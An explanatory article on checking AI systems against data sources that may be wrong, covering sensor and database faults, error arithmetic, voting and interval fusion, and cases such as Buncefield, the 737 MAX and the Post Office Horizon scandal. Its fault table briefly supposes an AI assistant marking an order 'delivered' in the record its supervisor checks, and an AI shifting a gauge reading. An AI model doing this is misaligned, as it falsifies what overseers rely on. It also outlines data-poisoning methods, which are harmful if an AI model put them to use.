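# Checking AI Systems Against Data Sources That May Be Wrong

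## What it means to check an AI against data, and how the data goes wrong

Checking an AI system against data means comparing its output with a separate record of the facts and accepting the output only if the two agree. The record can be a sensor reading, a database entry, an official register or an answer key, which is a list of stored answers for grading a model. These checks are cheap and don't need a person to run them, but they depend on the record being right. Sensors jam, databases go out of date, clerks mistype, and occasionally someone falsifies an entry. When the record is wrong, the check can accept wrong outputs and reject correct ones.

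Checking an AI system usually requires an outside record, because the system's own output rarely settles whether that output is true. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reference in a bibliography. An entry with authors, title, journal and year looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so the only way to find out is to search the literature. Early in 2026, the paper reports, about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that does not exist. Its general result is that if two runs of a system leave identical records, but only one of them kept to its goal, no monitor that reads only the record can judge both correctly. Adding more monitors of the same record does not help. The argument also applies to the outside source, since a gauge jammed at 150 gives the same reading as a working gauge when the true value is 150.

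### The truth, the source and the model

Suppose an AI system opens and closes the inlet valve of a water tank to keep the level between 50 and 250 on a scale from 0 to 300. It estimates the level from the flow in and out, and a gauge measures the level as well. Every minute a small program, the verifier, compares the estimate with the gauge reading and returns "pass" if they are within 5 units of each other. The scale and limits come from *A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection* (Oun, Das and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a tank to test a way of authenticating sensors. An ordinary industrial controller, not an AI, ran that tank.

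This set-up involves three water levels: the true level, the reading of the data source (here the gauge), and the AI's estimate. The verifier has only the reading and the estimate. If the water is at 240, the gauge reads 240 and the AI estimates 200, the verifier correctly returns "fail". If the water is at 240, the gauge reads 200 and the AI estimates 240, the verifier also returns "fail", but the AI was right, so this is a false negative. An operator who responds by making the AI follow the gauge makes things worse, because the AI will then fill the tank until the gauge reads 250, when the water is at 290. If the water is at 240 and the gauge and the AI both give 200, the verifier passes a wrong output, which is a false positive.

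Much of the AI industry calls the data source "ground truth", which blurs the distinction between the data and the truth. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* defines the term first as information known to be true, and then as the data set that developers treat as the correct answer. The article draws on 11 months of observing a health care organisation pilot five AI tools. The promised performance was impressive for all five, but several did extremely poorly. The article advises buyers to examine the data behind the accuracy figures before the figures themselves.

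In a simulation, the programmer sets the true values and can therefore keep all three levels separate. Saad Saoud's *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing* (2026) does this for a building's ventilation. It compares a controller acting on the true carbon dioxide level with one acting on a noisy, drifting sensor, under otherwise identical conditions. The two chose differently at 2.59% of steps with ordinary sensor error and at 7.00% with eight times the ordinary drift, but air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed. Taking the median of the last three readings, a standard precaution, raised the disagreement under ordinary conditions to 6.31% and brought no benefit. So a wrong reading does harm only when it changes a decision that matters. However, the result comes from a simulated building with a control problem that tolerates small errors, and Saad Saoud notes that a small error near a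 control threshold can have disproportionate consequences.

### How a source goes wrong

The table lists seven ways a source can be wrong. The database examples come from an online shop whose AI assistant answers customers' questions.

| What goes wrong | The tank's gauge | The shop's database |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | The gauge reads 20 units low at every level | The server's clock is an hour slow, so every order carries a time one hour too early |
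| Stuck value | The float jams and the gauge reads 150 all night | A faulty form writes "1" as the quantity of every new order |
| Drift | The gauge loses one more unit each day | Nobody records breakages, so the stock figure exceeds the shelf by a little more each week |
| Stale entry | The gauge transmits once an hour, and the tank has filled since | The listed price was right until this morning's sale began |
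| Entry about the wrong thing | An electrician has connected the neighbouring tank's gauge | A search for one kettle returns the record of a similar one |
| Poisoning | Somebody inserts false readings into the log from which the AI learns | Somebody plants a page of false specifications where the assistant will look them up |
| Tampering | The AI, or a circuit hidden in the sensor, shifts the reading | The assistant marks an order "delivered" in the record its supervisor checks |

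In every row of the table, the source keeps delivering data. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home sensors, separates faults that shut a sensor down, which at least show that something has happened, from faults that leave it running and reporting wrong values.

A jammed gauge helped cause one of Britain's worst industrial fires. On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot was filling with petrol. It had a gauge for the staff and, according to the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield* report, an independent switch meant to shut down operations if the level got too high. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) recounts that the gauge's reading stopped changing at around 3 a.m., while petrol kept arriving at 550 cubic metres an hour. The tank should have been full by 5.20. The safety switch also failed, pumping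 continued, and the depot exploded. A reading stuck at zero has the same effect faster. When Oun and colleagues forced their simulated gauge to zero for about a minute at a time, the controller kept filling the tank until it overflowed.

Sensors can also mislead without breaking. Three days after the Buncefield explosion, the upper reservoir at Taum Sauk, in Missouri, overflowed and collapsed. The *2005 Upper Taum Sauk Dam Failure Case History* attributes this to sensors that malfunctioned or were badly placed or programmed. They did not indicate that the reservoir was full, so the last pump kept running until water had been pouring over the wall for six to seven minutes.

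The categories overlap. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) points out that an offset may be the result of an earlier drift. Drift still deserves its own row because each reading looks consistent with the last, so a test for sudden jumps will never detect it.

Databases can return wrong values that look plausible. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call these silent errors in *RITE*, a test built from the workflows and logs of real e-commerce platforms. The lookup succeeds and the value has the right format, but it is wrong for the task. Their examples include the record of a similar but different item, a number moved into a neighbouring valid range, and a value that used to be correct. They excluded outdated values from the test, reasoning that an AI can recognise one only with earlier or dated evidence, which the AIs under test did not have.

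Data can also go stale in the middle of a task. When an agent (an AI that works through a task by calling tools) looks up a record, it gets a snapshot, and *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) observes that the snapshot may be out of date as soon as somebody changes the record. The agent itself can make that change. In many distributed databases, an update takes time to reach every copy, so an agent may cancel an order, read the record back to make sure, and find the order still open. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) lists this among four common failures. The check makes the action look like a failure even though it succeeded, so an agent that trusts the check may repeat the action.

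Poisoning and tampering often differ from the other rows only in their cause. Oun and colleagues simulated a sensor with a malicious circuit from a compromised supplier. The circuit lay dormant for an hour, then subtracted a constant from the level reading. It switched on three times, for 71 to 85 seconds each, and the tank overflowed the third time. The sensor's readings were the same as those from an ordinary constant offset. But with tampering, unlike with corrosion, an attacker can choose when the error occurs and how large it is.

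### From the source into the model

The faults described so far affect checks made while the system runs, but they can also enter earlier, in the data from which the model learned. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviews 27 studies of AI in physical equipment such as vehicles and industrial sensors, and sorts the reported problems into 16 concerns under two headings. Source quality covers where data came from and what happened to it on the way, including the condition of the sensor and any tampering or poisoning. Content quality covers whether the values suit the task, including their accuracy, completeness and age, and any shift in their overall pattern. For example, when a worn level sensor sends low readings, the wear is a problem of source quality and the readings are a problem of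 content quality.

The split is useful because a check for one kind of problem can miss the other kind. The neighbouring tank's gauge sends values that are fresh, complete and in range, so only someone who traces the cable will find the mistake. Tracing the cable proves where a reading came from, but not that it is correct.

*Federated Unlearning Framework for Digital Twin–Based Aviation Health Monitoring* (Kabashkin, 2025) describes a simulated fleet of aircraft that jointly train a monitor for hydraulic faults, each contributing updates to a shared model. From the 21st round of training, one aircraft's pressure sensors began to drift upwards, towards an error of 15%, slowly and steadily enough to escape local checks. By round 40 the shared monitor's recall, the proportion of real hydraulic faults it caught, had fallen from 91.1% to 78.3% across the whole fleet, because the model had learned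 to treat the inflated pressures as normal. Removing that aircraft's updates and recomputing the model brought recall back to 89.6%. This is a single simulated case, so the exact figures will not carry over to real fleets, but the mechanism probably will. A tank AI that learned from a drifting gauge would have the wrong baseline for a normal level, and a later check against that baseline would not reveal the error.

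Gopinath and colleagues see a recurring risk that a fault arising before training becomes part of the baseline, so that monitors comparing new data with the baseline miss it or catch only a late symptom. They assembled this pattern from 27 separate studies, none of which follows a fault the whole way or covers the full life of the data, from requirements through collection, labelling and training to use. Eleven of the studies deal with monitoring at run time, and only three with the integrity of training data or model updates. Independent reference data or a second sensor can stop this sequence, but there is little research on these early safeguards, and it is poorly connected to the research on monitoring.

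### Who is at fault in a disagreement

How often a "fail" means that the model is wrong depends on how good the model is, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. Take questions with a yes or no answer. Let the model err with probability *m* and the record with probability *r*, and assume for now that the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one makes a mistake in the other no likelier. The two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

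- the model alone is wrong with probability *m*(1 − *r*);
- the record alone is wrong with probability *r*(1 − *m*).

When the AI and the record are both wrong, which happens with probability *mr*, they give the same wrong answer and the check passes it. The table applies this to 10,000 checks against a record that is wrong 5% of the time.

| | Model errs 20% of the time | Model errs 2% of the time |
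|---|---|---|
| Both right (pass) | 7,600 | 9,310 |
| Model wrong, record right (fail) | 1,900 | 190 |
| Model right, record wrong (fail) | 400 | 490 |
| Both wrong (pass) | 100 | 10 |
| Model's share of the disagreements | 83% | 28% |

An operator who blames the model for every disagreement is right about five times in six with the weak model, but little more than one time in four with the strong one. The model is more likely than the data to be at fault exactly when its error rate *m* is higher than the data's error rate *r*, because *m*(1 − *r*) > *r*(1 − *m*) simplifies to *m* > *r*.

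The record is no worse in the second column than in the first. In both, the verifier passes 5% of the wrong outputs and fails 5% of the right ones. False alarms increase because there are more right outputs. Even a perfect model would fail 500 checks, all because of errors in the record, and score 95%, while a model that reproduced all the record's mistakes would score 100%.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) re-examined samples of 15 older tests on which models already scored highly. On most of them, more than half of the apparent model failures came from wrong answers in the key or from defective questions. Small errors in the key can also change how high-scoring models rank. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) finds the leading systems within a point of one another at choosing which meaning a word has in a sentence,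 so the few percent of wrong labels start to decide their order.

With weaker models, by contrast, most disagreements are the model's errors. In *TamilEOT* (2026), a model judges whether a telephone caller has finished speaking. About 97.1% of the labels are right, an estimate based on one listener and 197 clips, and the best model agrees with the labels 86.13% of the time. If the errors are independent, the formulas above imply that roughly four in five of those disagreements are the model's errors. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), an independent labeller reviewed the answers for a classifier called Laya, and disputed labels accounted for only 11% of its mistakes.

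The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the model's errors are independent of the record's. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that the chance of a labelling error varied more between documents than between labellers, with ambiguous texts causing most of the trouble. A model may well get the same texts wrong, and it certainly will if it learned from the same faulty record. Suppose that half of the strong model's 200 errors fall on entries where the record is also wrong. The undetected shared errors rise from 10 to 100, while the disagreements fall from 680 to 500. The check seems to be going better although it catches fewer of the model's mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues faced the same limit when they searched for bad questions. They inspected by hand every question on which at least one of several models disagreed with the key, and they point out that they would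 have missed a bad question on which every model agreed with it.

Medical statisticians have long had the same problem, because they must judge new diagnostic tests against older tests that also err. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, reanalysed a cell test for precancerous lesions that doctors had compared with biopsy. If biopsy is treated as always right, the cell test caught 65% of cases. But biopsy itself catches only about 74% of cases and wrongly flags 9% of healthy patients, and correcting for those errors raised the cell test's figure to 89%. The correction requires knowing the reference's error rates in advance, and it fails when the two tests tend to err on the same patients. A second published method gave 50% on the same data, so even when the reference's faults are known, the corrected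 figure depends on the method used.

Designers have four main views on what a system should do when the model and the source disagree. It can let the source decide, compare several sources, have the model check the source, or stop and ask a person. A model might check a source by comparing a tank reading with the value predicted from the flow into the tank. The choice depends on which is usually wrong when a model and its answer key disagree, whether AI systems notice bad data when they receive it, whether the error is accidental or deliberate, whether the AI can alter the data used to check it, and how well a model can learn from a source that is partly wrong.

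## The view that the data source should decide

The simplest rule for a disagreement is to use the data source's value, even if the AI's is correct. If the AI puts a tank's level at 240 and the gauge reads 200, the system uses 200. If a shop's AI assistant quotes £30 for a kettle and the database lists £35, the customer pays £35.

The case for this rule starts with the fact that language models' false statements read as smoothly as their true ones, as with the references to papers that do not exist. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stanford evaluation of legal research tools that vendors had advertised as free of hallucination, the usual word for fluent output that no source supports. The tools still invented citations and misstated court rulings. Invented values also often come with high confidence, so if a model could overrule a source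 whenever its confidence was high, the check would miss many of the errors it exists to catch.

Errors in a database are easier to manage than errors in a model. The same query returns the same entry until somebody changes it, and an auditor can see who made the entry and when, and ask that person about it. Once a clerk corrects a wrong price, every customer and program that reads the database gets the right one. A model's mistake isn't stored in an entry that someone can look up, no particular person entered it or is responsible for it, and it may come back when the question is reworded.

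Siding with the record also makes statistical sense, because it will be right in most disagreements as long as the record errs less often than the model. This holds even if the operator doesn't know which entries are wrong.

### Matching each value to its document

Răduță and colleagues at FlowX.AI, which sells AI systems to businesses, describe a design called HALO that shows how the rule can work in practice. HALO has six layers of protection, some of which use a language model as a judge. One part uses only string matching and arithmetic, with no model, to check each value that an AI extracts from a document against the document's text.

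Suppose an insurer's AI has to extract the total from a claim that lists it as €1,234.56. The checking program runs four weighted tests and adds up the results. The table shows the scores for a correct extraction and for one with two digits swapped.

| Test | Weight | AI returns €1,234.56 | AI returns €1,243.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figure appears in the document | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| It stands beside the label "Total Due:" | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
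| It has the format of an amount of money | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| It is in the plausible range for such a document | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **1.00** | **0.30** |

The program then compares the fields with one another. The line items should add up to the subtotal, the subtotal plus tax should equal the total, and the invoice date should come before the due date. The swapped digits fail this check too, because the items no longer add up to the total. A document with a low score goes to a person, so the wrong figure never reaches the payment system.

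These tests catch three kinds of error:

- a figure that is nowhere in the document, because the AI invented or miscopied it;
- a real figure in the wrong role, such as the tax returned as the total, which would score 0.60 with these weights because it lacks the right label;
- figures that contradict each other.

Some of this depends on careful settings. HALO accepts approximate matches where formatting differs, so a lenient setting would let through an error such as €1,243.56 for €1,234.56.

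The tests cannot catch an error that is already in the document unless it makes the figures inconsistent. If a garage bills €1,234.56 for work worth €1,034.56, and the line items add up to the billed total, an AI that copies the total scores 1.00. A forged invoice with consistent figures also passes, as does one that the garage has since replaced. The tests can also penalize a correct answer. If the AI notices a typing error in the total and returns the correct amount, the program scores it 0.30 and flags it because that amount does not appear in the text.

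Scanning can also introduce errors that the AI and the checking program share. If the scanning software misreads a 7 as a 1, both use the wrong number and agree. HALO grades the quality of each scanned page and sends any page below 85% to a stronger image-reading model. This reduces the problem, but it makes the check depend on a model again.

Răduță and colleagues tested the matching with a small public version, separate from their company's product, on 2,700 responses from RAGTruth. Human annotators had marked the claims in these responses that conflicted with the source text or had no basis in it. About 35% of the responses contained such a claim. The program flagged 84% of these, but only 42% of its flags were correct, which implies that it also flagged nearly two thirds of the sound responses. It did best on responses that turned a structured record into prose, where it caught 95% of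 the flawed ones and 65% of its flags were correct. On answers to open questions, only 21% of its flags were correct. The annotators assumed the source texts were right, so the test contains no cases of a wrong source.

A language model judging the same responses did much better than the matching program. Given one flawed and one sound response, it rated the flawed one as riskier about 85% of the time, compared with 64% for the program. Averaging the two scores was no better than using the judge's score alone. The judge also compares each response with the source, so this result is consistent with the view that the source should decide. But the comparison now relies on a second model, which may have the same blind spots as the first. Matching is a sensible choice for invoice totals and policy numbers, but with free text it would send so many sound answers to human reviewers that they might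 well stop paying attention.

### Making the source deserve its authority

Holders of this view argue that an organisation should put its effort into making the source reliable, because people know how to do that. They don't claim that every source is already reliable. The table lists six measures for making a source more reliable, the faults each one stops, and the faults it misses.

| Measure | What it stops | What still gets through |
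|---|---|---|
| Calibration: a technician compares the gauge with a known level and corrects it | A constant offset, and drift if the technician comes often enough | A float that jams the day after the visit |
| Timestamps and expiry: each entry carries its time, and the system refuses old ones | Stale entries | A stuck gauge that sends the same value with a new time |
| Records of origin: a log of where the data came from and what happened to it since | Entries about the wrong thing, such as the neighbouring tank | A false value from the right gauge |
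| Write permissions: only certain people and programs can change the record | Tampering by the assistant, poisoning by outsiders | A mistake or a lie by somebody with permission |
| Signed readings: the gauge attaches a code that only it can produce | Tampering on the way, and readings from an impostor | A false reading from the genuine gauge |
| Logs in which any later change shows | Secret changes to old entries | An entry that was false from the start |

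Official guidance recommends the last four. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, including operators of critical infrastructure.

Several of the recommendations rely on cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the code, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code. A company that downloads a data set can compute its hash and compare it with the publisher's. If the two differ, the file has changed.

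A digital signature also identifies the sender. The gauge uses a secret key to produce a code from its reading, and the receiver checks the code with a matching public key. The check fails if somebody on the network changes 240 to 200, but it succeeds if a malicious circuit inside the gauge makes the same change before the gauge signs, because the genuine gauge did send 200. The hidden circuit that flooded the simulated water tank was inside the sensor too. An attacker can also record a genuine signed reading and send it again the next day, so the gauge has to sign the time along with the level.

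Hashes can also protect a log. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if a clerk alters Monday's entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in Tuesday's. To hide the change, the clerk would have to rewrite every later entry, and even then anyone outside the company who had kept a copy of the latest hash could detect it. The agencies recommend a signed ledger that lets users add entries but not change old ones, so that no single party can alter the data undetected.

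These methods preserve whatever was in the data when somebody computed the hash, which can protect public data sets from later tampering. Some image data sets are lists of web addresses, and the owners of some of those addresses have let them lapse. In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys the lapsed addresses and puts different content there. According to the NSA, buying enough addresses to poison a data set often costs about $1,000, and for one data set it costs as little as $60. A hash beside each item on the list defeats this attack, because the new content doesn't match and the downloader discards it.

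Hashes don't detect frontrunning poisoning. The attacker edits Wikipedia shortly before one of its twice-monthly snapshots, so the snapshot contains the false text from the beginning and the hash matches. Analysts estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way. The agencies suggest saving the pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for reviewers to check them. Pages collected from the open web often have no curator and no original version to hash. For these, the agencies suggest trusting only what many different websites repeat, which amounts to comparing several sources.

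The guidance recommends content credentials, which are signed data attached to a file that can show where the file came from and who edited it, but it also says that these alone cannot tell a user whether the content is true. Of the six measures in the table, only calibration compares the source with the world. The other five protect data after a sensor has produced it or a clerk has typed it.

Some designers combine several checks into a score and defer to the source only when the score is high enough. Gopinath and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added noise to sensor data. As the score fell, the model's prediction errors rose, with a correlation of −0.95. This correlation under added noise does not show that the score would also fall for a gauge whose readings are steady but wrong.

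### The 737 MAX

Flight software that acted on a faulty sensor reading contributed to two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. A wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls if the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, gets too steep. The 737 MAX had two sensors for this angle, but the software used the reading of only one. MITRE's *You Call This Artificial “Intelligence”?* recounts that a faulty sensor indicated a stall when there was none, and an automated system responded by pointing the nose down. The software was not an AI, but it followed the rule that the data source decides.

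Most of the measures in the table would not have helped, because the reading was current and came from the aircraft's own sensor. A signature would have been valid, and a log would have preserved the wrong number. Only testing the value itself could have exposed the fault, for example by calibrating the sensor, checking that the angle was plausible or comparing it with the other sensor's reading. Boeing later equipped all models with an alert that tells pilots when the sensors disagree.

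### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

In the UK Post Office scandal, the data source was Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, and people who disagreed with it went to prison. Subpostmasters, who run local post office branches, kept their accounts on Horizon. When it showed more money than there was in the branch, the Post Office blamed the subpostmaster for the difference. The Law Gazette counts more than 900 convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, based on evidence from Horizon, which was not working properly.

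English law once required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had misused the computer, that it was operating properly at the time, and that any faults had not affected the output. Baroness Chakrabarti described this rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, in a House of Lords debate in February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office wanted the rule repealed because prosecutions might fail on technical requirements alone. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000.

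Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) paraphrased this as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. A lone defendant can rarely do so, because the evidence of a fault is inside a system that somebody else owns. In the February debate, Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, accepted that it is "extremely difficult" to prove that a computer is not working in those circumstances, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*.

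Reform has been slow. The ministry asked for evidence in January 2025 and stopped taking submissions on 15 April. In March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament, the opposition was still asking about the outcome. In February, Chakrabarti had proposed bringing back section 69. Levitt objected that the proposal also covered text messages, emails, medical records and printouts from the vehicle licensing agency, and that having to prove every device reliable could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. She thought there was a stronger case for a rule limited to convictions that rest solely or mainly on computer evidence.

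In March, Chakrabarti returned with a narrower amendment. It would have ended the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House that Levitt seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation. He also pointed out that criminal courts have kept running in France, which requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, in Germany, which requires systems to pass formal tests, and in India, which has a strict statutory process. Parallel Parliament records that Chakrabarti then withdrew the amendment, trusting the minister to continue the work. UK Parliament now lists the bill as the Victims and Courts Act 2026. The presumption stayed in place, and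 any change was left to the Criminal Procedure Rules.

The same argument continues over Capture, the software some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish told the House in March that the first Capture conviction was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing the appeal. He said the Post Office was still arguing that the computer cannot be wrong, according to Parallel Parliament.

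### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the rule can answer that both cases call for better sources. The 737 MAX already carried a second angle-of-attack sensor, and the software could have used it. An accident in which software forced the nose down is a weak argument for giving software more freedom to choose which readings to rely on.

On Horizon, defenders of this view can point out that section 69 was a version of their own rule, since it required proof that the source was reliable before the source could decide anything. The Ministry of Justice, in a statement quoted by BCS, the professional body for computing, blamed the wrongful convictions on deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence, and concluded that changing the presumption would not have given further protection. That conclusion is doubtful, because a court that has to satisfy itself that a system works must ask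 for its fault records, and the presumption made it easier not to ask. But the ministry's diagnosis still supports the defenders, because it implies that the failure was in how people examined and disclosed the source. Nothing in the case suggests that a language model could have determined from the same accounts how much cash was in the branch.

Arithmetic also supports their view. The strong model in the earlier example, which errs 2% of the time, was at fault in only 28% of its disagreements with the record. If the organisation cuts the record's error rate from 5% to 0.5%, the model is at fault in 80% of them, and siding with the record is again the better policy. Some sources are easier to correct than others. Recalibrating a gauge takes a technician an afternoon, but checking millions of customer records may cost more than the errors do.

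The organisation also has to discover that a source is wrong before it can fix it, and disagreements with a good model are useful evidence of errors. Defenders can accept this and keep the rule. The system follows the source now and logs the disagreement, and a person looks for patterns later. HALO already records which passages the AI retrieved, what it returned and how each check scored the result. If the Post Office had kept such a log and somebody independent had read it, shortfalls at hundreds of branches would have been a reason to examine Horizon.

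## The view that several independent sources should be compared

People who favour comparing sources think the design mistake in the 737 MAX was that its software ignored the second sensor. They say a system should read several sources and act on what most of them report, so that no single fault decides the outcome. Engineers call this redundancy, or having more than one way to learn the same fact. It lets a system cope with a wrong source without anyone first finding out which one it is.

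### How many sources a vote needs

If at most *q* sources are wrong at any time, and all the working ones report the same value, then a majority vote among 2*q* + 1 sources gives the correct value. At least *q* + 1 of them are working, which is more than half. For example, if a water tank has three gauges, one jammed at 200 and two working ones reading 240, the vote gives 240.

With only 2*q* sources, the *q* wrong ones may all report the same wrong value and tie with the *q* right ones. In the simplest case, one of two gauges is broken, and they read 240 and 200. The readings could be the same whichever gauge was broken, so no rule for counting votes can determine which is right.

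This is the worst case, in which the wrong sources agree with each other. If wrong sources never match, *q* + 2 sources are enough, because only the two right ones will agree. Accidental faults often produce different wrong answers, but an attacker who controls several sources can make them match.

Taking the majority answer from several sources greatly reduces errors if the sources fail independently. If each source is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions, a single source gives 500 wrong answers in 10,000, a majority of three gives about 73, and a majority of five gives about 12.

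### Sources that send different values to different receivers

Voting also depends on everyone counting the same votes. A plant may have several computers that receive the readings and must act alike, and a faulty component might send 240 to one of them and 200 to another. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this in terms of generals who surround a city, communicate only by messenger, and may have traitors among them. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent.

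Three generals cannot guarantee that the loyal ones will act on the same order if one of the three may be a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports being told to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must obey the order to attack. He must also attack if the commander is the traitor, because the two cases look the same to him. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

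The same limit applies to larger groups, which need at least 3*q* + 1 participants to cope with *q* traitors. If 3*q* generals were enough, three generals could each play the parts of *q* of them. One traitor among the three would control at most *q* parts, so the three could cope with him, which is impossible.

In a group of four generals, the loyal ones can agree on a decision even if one general is a traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what he received to the other two, and each takes the majority of his three values. If one lieutenant lies, the two loyal lieutenants each still have two correct values out of three. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three values, so they reach the same decision. This takes nine messages, while the full procedure for seven generals and two traitors takes 156.

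Lamport and colleagues show that the requirement is no lower for approximate agreement, such as agreeing on a time of attack to within ten minutes. With unforgeable signatures, the problem has a solution for any number of traitors, because a lieutenant can no longer misreport the order he received, and the lieutenants can compare orders to catch a commander who has signed two different ones. A single verifier that reads every gauge directly doesn't have this problem, so 2*q* + 1 gauges are enough.

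### Overlapping intervals

Working gauges rarely give exactly the same number, so counting identical readings does not work for measurements. In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, Marzullo (1990) replaced each reading with an interval that must contain the true value if the sensor is working. For example, a reading of 240 from a gauge accurate to within 5 units becomes the interval 235 to 245.

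If at most *q* of *n* sensors are wrong, the true value lies in at least *n* − *q* of the intervals. The method finds the lowest and highest values that lie in at least that many intervals and returns the range between them. The table shows the method applied to three gauges, at most one of which is wrong, so each end of the result must lie in at least two intervals.

| | Gauge A | Gauge B | Gauge C | Result |
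|---|---|---|---|---|
| C has jammed | 235–245 | 238–248 | 195–205 | 238–245 |
| A and C do not overlap | 230–240 | 238–248 | 246–256 | 238–248 |
| C is far too vague | 230–240 | 240–250 | 230–250 | 230–250 |

In the first row, C's interval doesn't overlap the result, so C must be faulty. In the second row, either A or C is wrong, but the method can't determine which. Its result includes values, such as 243, that lie only in B's interval and so cannot be right. Marzullo accepted this so that the control program always receives a single interval.

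In the third row, A and B are working and the level is exactly 240, but C gives an interval twice as wide as it should. The result is as wide as C's interval. Adding a fourth gauge that works and gives 235 to 245 would narrow the result to 235 to 245. Marzullo proved that if faulty sensors can give intervals that are too wide, a system needs more than 3*q* sensors to guarantee a result no wider than some working sensor's interval.

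Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used a computer to check the proof that the result of Marzullo's method always contains the true value. He generally prefers a later method by Schmid and Schossmaier, because small changes in the readings cause only small changes in its result. Marzullo's method lacks this property. In the second row, if C gave 248 to 258, it would just touch B's interval and the result would be 238 to 248. If C rose by another 0.1, the two intervals would no longer overlap and the result would shrink to 238 to 240.

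### Systems that change over time

A controller often needs information that some of its sensors cannot measure. A train's controller, for example, needs both position and speed. It can calculate speed from position readings taken a second apart, but it cannot work out where the train is from a speedometer alone. Control engineers call a system observable if its sensor readings over time are enough to work out its whole state.

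*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) discusses the equivalent of the voting rule for such systems. When the sensors have no noise, a system can recover its state despite *q* corrupted sensors if and only if it would still be observable after losing any 2*q* of its sensors.

The reason is again that two explanations can tie. Suppose that without some set of 2*q* sensors, the remaining sensors cannot distinguish state X from state Y. Split the set into two halves of *q* sensors each. If the true state is X and an attacker makes the first half report Y, the readings are the same as if the true state were Y and the attacker had made the second half report X. A tie is impossible if the system stays observable after losing any 2*q* sensors. Two explanations that each treat at most *q* sensors as corrupted exclude at most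 2*q* in total, and the remaining sensors, which both treat as correct, are enough to determine the state. Mishra and colleagues connect this with error-correcting codes, which can repair *q* wrong symbols only if any two valid messages differ in at least 2*q* + 1 places. A similar 2*q* threshold appears in reinforcement learning when the rewards a program learns from may be corrupt.

The number of sensors can be misleading. A train with two position sensors and three speedometers cannot tolerate one corrupted position sensor, since removing both position sensors leaves no way to find the train. A simple count of its five sensors would wrongly suggest that it could tolerate two faults.

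Noise makes the task harder because even working sensors then disagree slightly. With three sensors, one of them possibly corrupted, Mishra and colleagues test each pair. They estimate the state from the pair's readings with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noise. Then they check over a long period whether the readings differ from the filter's predictions by more than noise would explain. A corrupted sensor can pass this test, but only if its effect is small enough that the estimate still meets the guaranteed accuracy. The number of groups to test grows quickly with the number of sensors. With 20 sensors and 5 corrupted, there are 15,504 groups of 15, so Mishra and colleagues use a logic solver to avoid testing them all.

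Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, recovers a system's state even when more than half the sensors are corrupted. In one example, an attacker corrupts four of six sensors. Liu works out the state separately from each sensor's readings over several time steps. The two uncorrupted sensors give the same answer and the other four give four different wrong ones, so the matching pair identifies the true state.

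This requires three further assumptions:

- the attacker corrupts the same sensors throughout;
- the system stays observable after losing any *q* + 1 sensors, which in this example means that every sensor is sufficient on its own;
- the false readings do not agree on a wrong state.

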